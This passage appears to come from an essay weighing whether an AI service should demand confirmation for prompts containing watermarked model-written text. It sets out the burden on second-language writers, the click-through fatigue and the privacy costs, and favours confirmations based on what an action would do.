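Checks on marked text would mainly affect people who use a model to write. Some do so for convenience, but others write in a second language or find typing difficult. Suppose a programmer who thinks in Portuguese has a model translate all 40 of her prompts each day. At the detection rates above, she would get about 32 confirmation requests a day. A colleague who writes her own English would get one every two or three days, even if she retypes ideas from a chatbot.

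Each confirmation takes only a click, but the people asked to confirm most often will probably become the quickest to click without reading, so the check would protect them least. The service could exempt users who declare that they draft with a model. But anyone who pastes a model's suggestions could truthfully declare the same, and the service would then stop checking many of the prompts it was meant to catch.

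The provider could also use its log to exempt requests that began with the user, such as the Portuguese original. That is fairer, but the provider would have to search her stored conversations to avoid asking her a question.

The most convincing reply is to decide whether to ask for confirmation based on what an action would do. The translator and her colleague then get the same question before deleting the same functions, and neither has to explain how she wrote her prompt. The objection is strong against refusing marked text or questioning everyone who sends it, but much weaker against keeping a record, as long as nobody treats the record as evidence that the request wasn't the user's own.
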